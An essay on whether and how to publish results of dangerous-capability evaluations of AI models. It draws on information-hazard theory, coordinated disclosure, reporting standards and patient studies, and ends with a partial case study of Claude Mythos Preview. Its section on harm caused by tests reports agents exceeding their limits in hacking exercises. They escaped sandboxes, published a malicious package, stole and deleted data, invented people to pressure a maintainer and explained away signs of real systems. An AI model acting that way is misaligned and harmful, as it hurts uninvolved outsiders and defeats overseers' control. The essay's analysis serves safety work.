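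Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. Their example is a clock with no markings and 60 possible positions for its hand. A glance narrows the hand's position only to three neighbouring ones. You can bet on whether the position is odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if you win. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd" and you buy the losing bet. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look, because then you would buy neither bet. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right account of what a glance tells you. The exception probably matters little for AI testing, where evaluators usually know exactly what score they got, even if they aren't sure what it means.

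**Other people may see the result.** In Good's proof, only the decision-maker learns it. If others also learn it, they may act in ways that leave the decision-maker worse off. This is a risk with competitors as well as attackers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own AI and can publish a verified warning. Defenders who see the warning fix their software. But a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, even though it now knows that the hazard is real.

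In Ding's model, the laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often. The competitor knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of a lead than it otherwise would, but it may still speed up.

Such warnings still make an accident less likely overall if the laboratory's only reason to publish them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. It then publishes only when it expects the defenders' work to reduce the risk by more than the competitor's rush increases it. This may no longer hold if laboratories are paid to report hazards, because a laboratory may publish a warning for the money even when the competitor's response will do more harm than the defenders can prevent. Ding finds that some payment can still reduce the risk if the laboratory has little to lose from an accident, since it would otherwise stay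 silent too often, but that too large a payment increases the risk again.

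## Information hazards and harm caused by the test itself

Attackers can read a published warning as easily as competitors can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A false positive is not an information hazard because it isn't true, and an attacker who believed one would mostly waste time.

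Three of Bostrom's kinds of information hazard matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once one country had built an atomic bomb, for example, others knew it could be done. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm and don't know which would work best, so a list of what defenders fear most shortens their search.

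All three can arise in a dangerous capability evaluation, but at different steps.

| Step | What could leak | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attacks experts think most likely to succeed | Attention |
| Tasks | Dangerous questions with their correct answers | Data |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and training that brought out the ability | Data |
| Transcripts | Everything the model wrote while doing the task | Data |
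| Headline result | That a particular model can do it | Idea and attention |

Elicitation is an awkward case because evaluators and attackers both want to get the most out of the model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that leaked elicitation methods could help people misuse both current and future models. Leaked results might also steer attackers towards research they had not thought promising, and a high risk estimate might give them a reason to steal a model. These arguments are plausible, but neither Thurnherr nor Bostrom tried to measure how often such things happen.

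The more surprising a headline is, the more it gives away. Attackers learn very little from hearing that a leading model is good at hacking, but they may learn a lot from hearing that a little-known open-weight model is unusually good at one step of making a weapon.

### Disclosure when no patch is coming

Security researchers handle dangerous information through a routine called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The company writes a patch, its customers install it, and the finder then publishes the details. If the company does nothing, the finder usually publishes anyway after the deadline.

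Delaying publication of a software flaw works because the secret only has to last until the patch is ready. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw while every customer was exposed. If the finder never published, the company would have less reason to write a patch and customers would have less reason to install it.

Coordinated disclosure, in which a tester reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, suits jailbreaks of a hosted model fairly well, since the developer can block the trick before the tester describes it publicly. It doesn't suit a dangerous capability that nobody can remove, because there is no fix after which publishing becomes safe. The deadline may still lead a developer to restrict a hosted model, but published weights can't be recalled.

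When there is no fix to wait for, testers can, for example, delay publication until the people who run a vulnerable system have had time to prepare, or until attackers could find the ability for themselves. The *Issue Brief* on biology tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly allows evaluators to share an exploitable weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

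If no fix exists, withholding findings for 12 months makes sense only if they will be less useful to attackers by then. That is probably true for hacking. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so by then attackers can probably download a model with the same ability and test it themselves. A method for making a biological weapon, however, could stay useful for decades.

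### When a rumour is enough

Coordinated disclosure also relies on most attackers being unable to exploit a hint. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described how quickly that is changing. According to his account, relayed by Willison (2026), maintainers shared a patch for discussion and expected to have a week or two before releasing it, but a project website began receiving probes for the flaw within about ten minutes.

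Madhavapeddy then looked for the exploit as an attacker would. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find it "just by knowing roughly what it was about", as quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). Willison concluded that the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret while volunteers prepare a patch no longer seems to work for open-source software.

This is one maintainer's experience, and a probe is not a successful attack. Still, Madhavapeddy's own experiment doesn't depend on who sent the probes. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview uncovered real flaws in other people's software before fixes existed. An evaluator in that position can't assume that a vague public notice is safe.

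A dangerous capability differs from a software flaw because knowing about it doesn't give an attacker the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the attacker still has to get past its safeguards. But an attacker can download and use a model whose weights are public, so reporting only that it has the capability may help them almost as much as publishing the details.

Bostrom thought a general idea could be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details. AI agents can now do much of that work when the target is software, which makes idea hazards more like data hazards. The change seems smaller in biology, based on Active Site's 2025 trial, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without it.

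### How much to publish

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the information from a biology test into three tiers.

| Who may see it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the general field, an outline of the methods, who took part, results on public question sets and the study's limitations. Usually also the models tested, sample tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings |
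| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results and an outline of the elicitation |
| Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data and private question sets |

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about elicitation, and many wanted evaluators to publish their methods. The Forum suggested that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent, or their general approach, and share the rest with trusted networks.

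The tiers also depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, evaluators may publish little more than its overall risk level. Some experts wanted more openness than usual when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because there is less to hide. Readers would then get more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones.

That may be sensible for any one report, but it creates a problem across several. If a developer usually publishes ten pages on biology and then publishes one sentence, attackers can guess why. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires in this way, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the test what it will publish and keeping to the same format whatever the score. It would then have to publish less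 about safe models than it otherwise could.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, began from the opposite complaint, that developers publish too little for anyone to judge their claims. STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from companies, governments and elsewhere. A developer that follows it reports:

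- the threat the test is meant to detect, and what score would show that the ability is present or absent
- the number of questions, an example, and how the developer graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how testers elicited its abilities
- average or best scores, with the uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people did on the same questions, or why there is no such comparison
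- what the developer concluded, what evidence would change its mind, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release

The standard grades the report and not the test, so a poor test could get full marks if the developer described it fully.

STREAM asks developers to publish details about elicitation that the Forum would mostly keep within trusted networks. It handles such conflicts by letting developers leave out anything dangerous if they show it to an independent body, such as AISI, and print that body's statement in the report. This seems well suited to detection-only results, because readers can learn that someone outside the company has seen the evidence, and the statement reveals little to attackers.

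But the outside body may not be very independent. Thurnherr points out that government institutes rely on companies' cooperation and may lose access if they share too much. An institute in that position may also hesitate to contradict a company in print.

### What secrecy costs

A company can use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when this is happening. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. Unlike those companies, an AI developer can claim that publishing the truth would help attackers, and sometimes it will be right.

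The White House has also kept its testing framework unpublished, so independent researchers can't check whether the tests would catch the hazards that matter.

People who could build a defence may also never hear that one is needed. This is especially serious when the developer has no fix, because any protection then has to come from somebody else. A specialist in another field, such as a laboratory supplier or a network engineer, may see a way to address a hazard that the developer considers unfixable.

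Publicity about an accident in testing can lead another developer to discover its own, as happened in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, the disclosure led the company to review its past tests. It found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, apparently without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time.

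### When the test itself does harm

By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic (2026) reported that all four occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

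Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

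AISI had a similar accident, though it had connected the models to the internet on purpose, to match what a human attacker could use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of an exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

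In the worst incident, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on somebody being alert.

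AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. Some runs contained a mistake that made the exercise look impossible within its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. The agents' actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, which had prompted Anthropic to check its records but did not prevent AISI's accident.

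Both organisations stopped some of their testing. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside evaluators, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on August 31 that both had resumed under new rules. Tests now run without internet access by default. Evaluators should check that the environment is sealed and the task solvable, tell the model what it must not touch, and use a live monitor to end any run that goes out of bounds.

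AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations.

These accidents matter for detection-only testing because a pre-mitigation test needs the same conditions that made them possible. Evaluators switch off the safeguards and encourage the model to try hard. This is harmless with a weak model, but the risk grows with the ability the test is meant to measure. It falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as the volunteer maintainer. A test that can't help protect the public is hard to justify if it also exposes the public to an attack.

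Sealing the test environment removes most of this risk but may make the results less reliable. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

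Even so, a sealed test is often good enough. In September AISI showed, using simulations that put nobody outside the institute at risk, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models did.

### Publishing, telling a few people, or not testing

Suppose evaluators have safely confirmed a hazard that the developer can't fix. Publishing the finding helps if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. If publishing would increase attacks by 50%, defenders would have to use the finding to prevent more than a third of that larger total for the public to be better off, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. If defenders can do nothing, any increase in attacks leaves the public worse off.

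Much then depends on how many people could act. If a model can help someone get dangerous DNA sequences past suppliers' checks, the people who can respond are the suppliers and a few officials, so evaluators can tell them privately and have no need to tell anyone else how the method works. But nobody can privately warn every small company that a downloadable model can break into its network. Evaluators have to publish in that case, though they can describe the danger in general terms and focus on what companies should do. AISI's incident report did this by recommending basic security measures and a free government warning service.

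When evaluators warn only a few people, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the public can't see whether the recipients acted on the warning. Evaluators could reduce the second problem by setting a date for publishing at least the main finding, or by asking an independent body to follow up.

Not running the test avoids both leaks and accidents, but if the model is already public, it rarely keeps attackers from learning what the model can do. They can download the model and test it themselves, while defenders won't have the results. If the model is unreleased, the developer would have to make the release decision without knowing what the model can do.

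The case for not testing is strongest when the test itself would create the danger. For example, to find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become in biology, evaluators might train it further on hazardous material. They would then have a more dangerous model, which somebody could steal. If no one could use the finding to protect people, evaluators should not run that test and should use a more limited one instead, such as written questions that don't require a complete procedure.

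A tester that can't yet contain a capable agent has a good reason to wait, as AISI did. But two months is a long delay when open-weight models may be only four months behind the best closed ones, so testers would do better to build secure environments before they need them.

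## What patients do with results that cannot be treated

People don't always act on warnings. Medical researchers have followed people who learned of a risk their doctors could not remove. Much of the evidence comes from studies of Huntington's disease, the inherited risk of Alzheimer's disease, and Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually damages movement, thinking and behaviour, and is always fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and since 1993 a blood test has shown with near certainty who has it. As of 2025, no treatment slowed the disease, according to *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*.

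Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the predictive test for it. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) collected data on 9,407 tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk had taken the test, though they had to infer the number at risk from how common the disease is. *Huntington's disease*, a primer for general physicians, attributes the low uptake mainly to the lack of a treatment. But Baig and colleagues point out that some people don't know that a relative has the disease, and others may have trouble getting to a clinic.

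Centres recorded why about half of those tested had chosen to take the test, and people could give more than one reason. Of this group, about 71% wanted to reduce uncertainty, 58% to plan for the future, 38% to inform relatives and 23% to decide about having children. Only 10% mentioned hope for future treatments.

People's plans before the test are a poor guide to what they do afterwards. Mandich, Lamp and colleagues (2017), in *1993–2014*, describe 299 people who applied for the test in Genoa. Of the 120 who filled in a questionnaire, 74% said they would ask for prenatal testing if they had the gene. Only 11 of those who turned out to have it (17%) came back for prenatal testing during the study. The gap is large, although some of the others may not have had a pregnancy or may have gone to another clinic.

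When the test was new, doctors feared that bad results would drive people to suicide. *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide* (Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues, 1999) surveyed testing centres around the world and gathered information on 4,527 people. Forty-four of them (0.97%) had a crisis after the result: five killed themselves, 21 attempted to, and 18 entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who died already had signs of the disease, as did about half of the other 39.

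The news itself probably contributed to some of these crises. Thirteen people without symptoms had a crisis within a year of the test, and 11 of them had learned that their risk was higher. In Britain about 45% of results are positive, so if the news made no difference, one would expect about six of the 13 to have had a positive result. Crises were also more likely among people who were unemployed or had a recent psychiatric history.

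These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group of at-risk people who never took the test, and centres could report only the crises they knew about. Huntington's disease also raises the risk of suicide whether or not someone takes a predictive test. In *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased*, Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) used English health records to estimate that people with the disease have about nine times the odds of dying by suicide.

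Later research also suggests that severe reactions are uncommon. *Improving follow up after predictive testing in Huntington's disease* (Stopford, Ferrer-Duch and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with the gene tend to be most anxious and depressed in the first two months after the result. People without it can also struggle, perhaps because they had built their lives around expecting to fall ill, and their distress peaks after about six months. After a year the two groups are about equally distressed, although some people have lasting difficulties.

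All of this evidence comes from people who chose to be tested and had counselling first. Those who expected to cope badly may have avoided testing. In Genoa, Mandich and colleagues found no record of a suicide attempt or psychotic episode, but only about a third of those tested came back for long-term follow-up.

### Alzheimer's risk and the REVEAL trials

Testing for Alzheimer's risk gives a much less certain answer. People with the ε4 version of the APOE gene are more likely to develop the disease, but many never do. The REVEAL study, a series of American randomised trials, examined what happened when healthy people learned which version they had. When the first trials ran, doctors had no treatment that slowed the disease.

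In the first trial, researchers tested 162 people who had a close relative with Alzheimer's. They told one group their APOE result along with an estimate of their lifetime risk. The other group received only an estimate based on age, sex and family history. Bemelmans, Tromp and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, give these results after one year:

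| | Told they had ε4 | Told they did not | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–63) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Depression (0–60) | 8.3 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Distress about the test (0–75) | 8.5 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Changed something to prevent Alzheimer's | 52% | 24% | 30% |
| Changed medicines or vitamins | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Changed diet | 20% | 11% | 7% |
| Changed exercise | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Changed long-term care insurance | 17% | 2% | 4% |

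Bad news did not make people more anxious or depressed in general. People who learned they had ε4 were more distressed about the test than people who learned they did not, but hardly more than people who were not told their result. Most of the difference between the two informed groups seems to come from the relief of those who got good news.

Many people with ε4 made changes, but mostly to the pills they took. Few exercised more, and nobody had shown that any of these changes would prevent the disease. Changing long-term care insurance makes more sense as a response, because it pays for the nursing that a person with dementia may need. However, the insurance percentages represent only a handful of people. In the second trial, people with ε4 were again more likely to have changed their cover or to be planning to (24% against 9%).

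Christensen, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*, found that people's responses to their results depended on whether they had sought the test. Of the 795 people they studied from the second and third trials, about two-thirds had come forward themselves, for example after seeing an advertisement, and the researchers had approached the rest. Among those who came forward, 20% of people with ε4 intended to change their long-term care insurance, compared with 5% of people without it. Among those the researchers had approached, the figures were 5% and 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changes in diet and mental exercise followed a similar pattern.

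The REVEAL trials probably understate how upsetting such news could be for the general public. They excluded people who were already severely anxious or depressed, and many others dropped out before hearing their result, including 41% of those the researchers had approached. How people hear the news may also matter. In the second trial, those who had a full session with a genetic counsellor before the test scored 2.8 for distress after six weeks, compared with 8.2 for those who got a brochure and then heard the result from a doctor.

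Bemelmans and colleagues also describe a possible harm that mood questionnaires would miss. In a separate study of 144 people, those who knew they had ε4 remembered less of a story than those who had it and didn't know, scoring 22.9 out of 50 on immediate recall compared with 31.9. They may have done worse because they expected to. But the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random, and the two groups remembered a drawing about equally well.

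### Duchenne screening in Wales

Duchenne muscular dystrophy weakens a boy's muscles until he can no longer walk, usually by his teens, and most patients die between their teens and thirties. In 1990 Wales began offering parents of newborn boys a test for the disease, with a leaflet that said it had no cure.

*Newborn screening for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Parsons, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) covers the programme's first eight years. About 92% of boys had the test, a far higher uptake than for Huntington's. This doesn't show that nearly all parents wanted to know, because midwives were taking blood from the baby anyway, and one mother said later that she would have refused if she had realised the disease was untreatable.

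The researchers interviewed 20 families whose sons had the disease. Seventeen favoured newborn screening, two were undecided, and one regretted the early diagnosis. By the time the boys were four, 13 of the 15 families interviewed again were in favour and none was against. The mothers' anxiety was slightly above normal in the first year (13.7, where the normal range is 9 to 12) but had returned to normal by the second interview. The researchers found no sign that mothers rejected their babies, one of the main fears about screening.

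Parents valued the time to arrange housing, schooling and physiotherapy before their son understood what was wrong. Fifteen of the 20 families had wanted more children, but after the diagnosis four decided against it and 11 waited. Four later pregnancies in these families and among their relatives ended in abortion because the fetus had the mutation. Whether that counts as a benefit of screening depends on one's view of abortion.

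For comparison, Parsons and colleagues interviewed 16 families whose sons had been diagnosed after symptoms appeared. On average, the mothers had waited almost two years for a diagnosis after raising their concerns with a health professional. Fourteen of the 16 families would have preferred newborn screening.

The test made a fair number of errors. *Newborn bloodspot screening for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports that over 21 years the test found 56 cases among 343,170 boys, raised 79 false alarms and missed at least 13 cases. The UK National Screening Committee's *Newborn Screening for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2016) says that a 2012 review advised against screening, partly because of doubts about the test's accuracy.

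Treatments for Duchenne have since appeared, though none is a cure. American regulators had approved eight by April 2024, including steroids and a gene therapy, according to Bhattacharyya, Campoamor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Benefits and Harms Associated with Early Diagnosis*. Chien, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Duchenne muscular dystrophy newborn screening*, say their hospital in Taiwan began screening in 2021 because treatment had become available. Recent opinions on screening therefore reflect the value of treatment as well as the value of knowing.

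Bhattacharyya and colleagues surveyed 45 American parents who each had two children with the disease. In most of these families, doctors had diagnosed the younger child earlier because of the older one. On a scale from −1 (harm) to +1 (benefit), parents rated early diagnosis at +0.39 overall. They rated being prepared for school at +0.79 and increased worry at −0.40. A patient group that supports earlier diagnosis helped run the survey, and parents who had already raised one child with the disease would have been better prepared for the second in any case.

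Parents in another American survey were less enthusiastic about knowing early for its own sake. Crossnohere, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic experiences of Duchenne families and their preferences for newborn screening*, asked 65 families when they would have liked to learn of the diagnosis. About 30% would have chosen the newborn period whatever treatments existed. Of the rest, 93% would have wanted to know then if a treatment worked best at that age. Yet all the families said knowing would have affected at least one major decision, such as where to live. Parents may therefore see practical uses for a diagnosis and still prefer a few years without it. The researchers had emailed 2,059 addresses, so the survey covered only a small part of the community.

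### Why habits rarely change

People mostly don't act more on news of a risk they can reduce than on news of an untreatable disease. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials in which researchers gave people a genetic estimate of their risk of diseases such as lung cancer, diabetes or heart disease. The trials covered only diseases that a change in behaviour might help prevent, so they excluded Huntington's.

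| | Trials | People | Estimated effect of genetic results | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking (1 = no effect) | 6 | 2,663 | 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Better diet (0 = no effect) | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| More exercise (0 = no effect) | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |

Hollands and colleagues also found no effect on drinking, taking medication, protecting the skin from the sun or attending screening. Learning their results did not make people more anxious or depressed. The researchers rated most of the evidence as low quality, and the range of possible effects on smoking is wide enough to include a useful benefit. But the exercise result makes a large effect on exercise unlikely.

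One of the 18 trials was the first REVEAL trial, in which people with ε4 reported more changes than others. Its result is compatible with the combined estimate, because a single trial can differ from the average and most of the reported changes involved pills rather than exercise.

The rest of the conflict seems to come from what the researchers measured. Hollands and colleagues studied habits and did not examine whether people bought insurance or changed their plans for children. A person can arrange insurance once, but has to decide every week to exercise. Smokers also know that smoking is dangerous before they take a genetic test, so the result may add little. By contrast, a couple who learn that their son has Duchenne have a new reason to delay another pregnancy.

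The certainty of the result may also matter. A Huntington's test predicts almost with certainty whether someone will get the disease, whereas most of the genes in the combined trials change the odds only somewhat. Christensen and colleagues also found that people who seek out a test are more likely to use its result. No trial has separated these explanations. Still, the studies are fairly consistent with each other if people often use such results to plan but seldom change their habits because of them.

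### From patients to companies and governments

Companies and governments don't grieve, so patients' distress in these studies is little guide to how they would react to a dangerous capability evaluation. They also have rivals, budgets and reputations to consider. An AI developer that delays a model because of a bad result might lose customers to one that ignores its result, and patients face no such competition. At most, we can use these studies to find questions to ask about AI.

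The response to a result may depend on whether it calls for a single decision or a lasting change of habit. A developer about to release a model, or a government setting next year's budget for cyber defence, faces a single decision, somewhat like a couple planning another child. A general warning that companies should install security updates faster is more like advice to exercise. Organisations may be better than individuals at changing habits, because they can write a procedure and pay someone to follow it. But they may be worse if the staff who receive the warning have no authority over the people who would have to change.

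Organisations may also be more likely to act on results they asked for. If they resemble the REVEAL participants, a company will probably do less about an unrequested warning from a government institute than about one from an institute it had invited to test its model. But a company may find an unwelcome warning harder to ignore than a person would, since its customers or regulators may hear of it too.

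False alarms may also make people less willing to accept further testing. Parsons and colleagues interviewed 18 Welsh families whose sons had an abnormal first test and a normal second one. The families were no more anxious than others, but three of the mothers said they would not have another baby tested. Developers that hold back a model because of a false alarm might become similarly reluctant to give outside evaluators access.

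Patients mostly used their results to protect themselves and their families, which was the purpose of the test. A person who learns of a high Alzheimer's risk and then buys long-term care insurance may shift some of the cost of care to an insurer that doesn't know the result. A developer could likewise respond to a bad evaluation result by limiting its legal liability, which would protect the company but not the people an attacker might harm.

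Organisations' stated plans may be as unreliable as those of the applicants in Genoa. To find out whether warnings work, researchers need to compare what developers and governments did after receiving one with what they would probably have done without it.

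## Claude Mythos Preview: a hazard found before the fixes existed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model was very good at hacking, and the company had no safeguard it considered adequate. Much of what people did about the warning over the next eight months is on the public record.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Because the standard tests had become too easy, and a model can sometimes solve a known problem from memory, the researchers had it look for new flaws in real software. They gave each copy of the model, which had no internet access, a program to examine and a short request to find a vulnerability. Another copy then checked whether the flaw was real and important.

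The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. On a set of Firefox flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though against a version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

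Anthropic learned from these tests that its model could hack and that widely used programs contained thousands of flaws. The people who maintain those programs had so far patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. They knew how to write patches, but nobody knew how to remove the model's hacking ability while keeping its other abilities. The hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack.

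### Hashes in place of details

Anthropic couldn't describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but outsiders couldn't check its claims without the descriptions. It dealt with this by publishing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or make a different file that matches it. The procedure is:

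1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and publishes the report's hash.
2. The maintainers fix the flaw, or a deadline passes.
3. Anthropic publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the report's hash and compare it with the published one.

If the two match, Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash. The deadline was 135 days after Anthropic told the maintainers.

Before the third step, a hash proves little. Carlini and colleagues note that the hashed file could be empty. A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that nobody else had found it. A company could publish many hashes and later reveal only the impressive reports. Anthropic limits this problem by keeping a public ledger of its hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a hash stays on the ledger even if the company withdraws the finding, so readers can count the withdrawals.

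So in April, outsiders had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust. The method works for software because most flaws eventually become safe to describe. It would be much less useful if the finding were a way to make a biological weapon, because the developer might never be able to publish the report.

### Banks, regulators and outside tests

Financial officials reacted before outsiders could have checked the claims. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The first reports relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on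 television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey also saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026). On May 15 the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, warned in a joint statement that leading models were already "exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in hacking, and told firms to plan for the risk.

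Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave officials evidence from outside the company selling the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. As in the later test of Kimi K3, the result did not extend to well-defended networks.

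None of these officials needed a fix to act. But much of the advice to companies was familiar, such as installing updates promptly, controlling access and keeping logs. It is hard to tell how much banks changed as a result, because they rarely publish details of their defences.

### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and the company stood to gain if customers believed its model was unusually powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

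Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests to study exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's results also differed by version. The version in its first report failed to complete a second simulated network, called "Cooling Tower", but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners completed it in three of ten attempts.

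The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, serious flaws in the public record were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the increase may have come partly from more searching. A security startup, AISLE, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier AI tools.

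Epoch AI concluded that much of the practical gain probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. If so, both defenders and attackers could have found many of these flaws earlier with models already on sale. Withholding Mythos Preview mainly kept attackers from getting help exploiting flaws.

### The staged release

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the aim was to repair important software before other developers had equally capable models. The company planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

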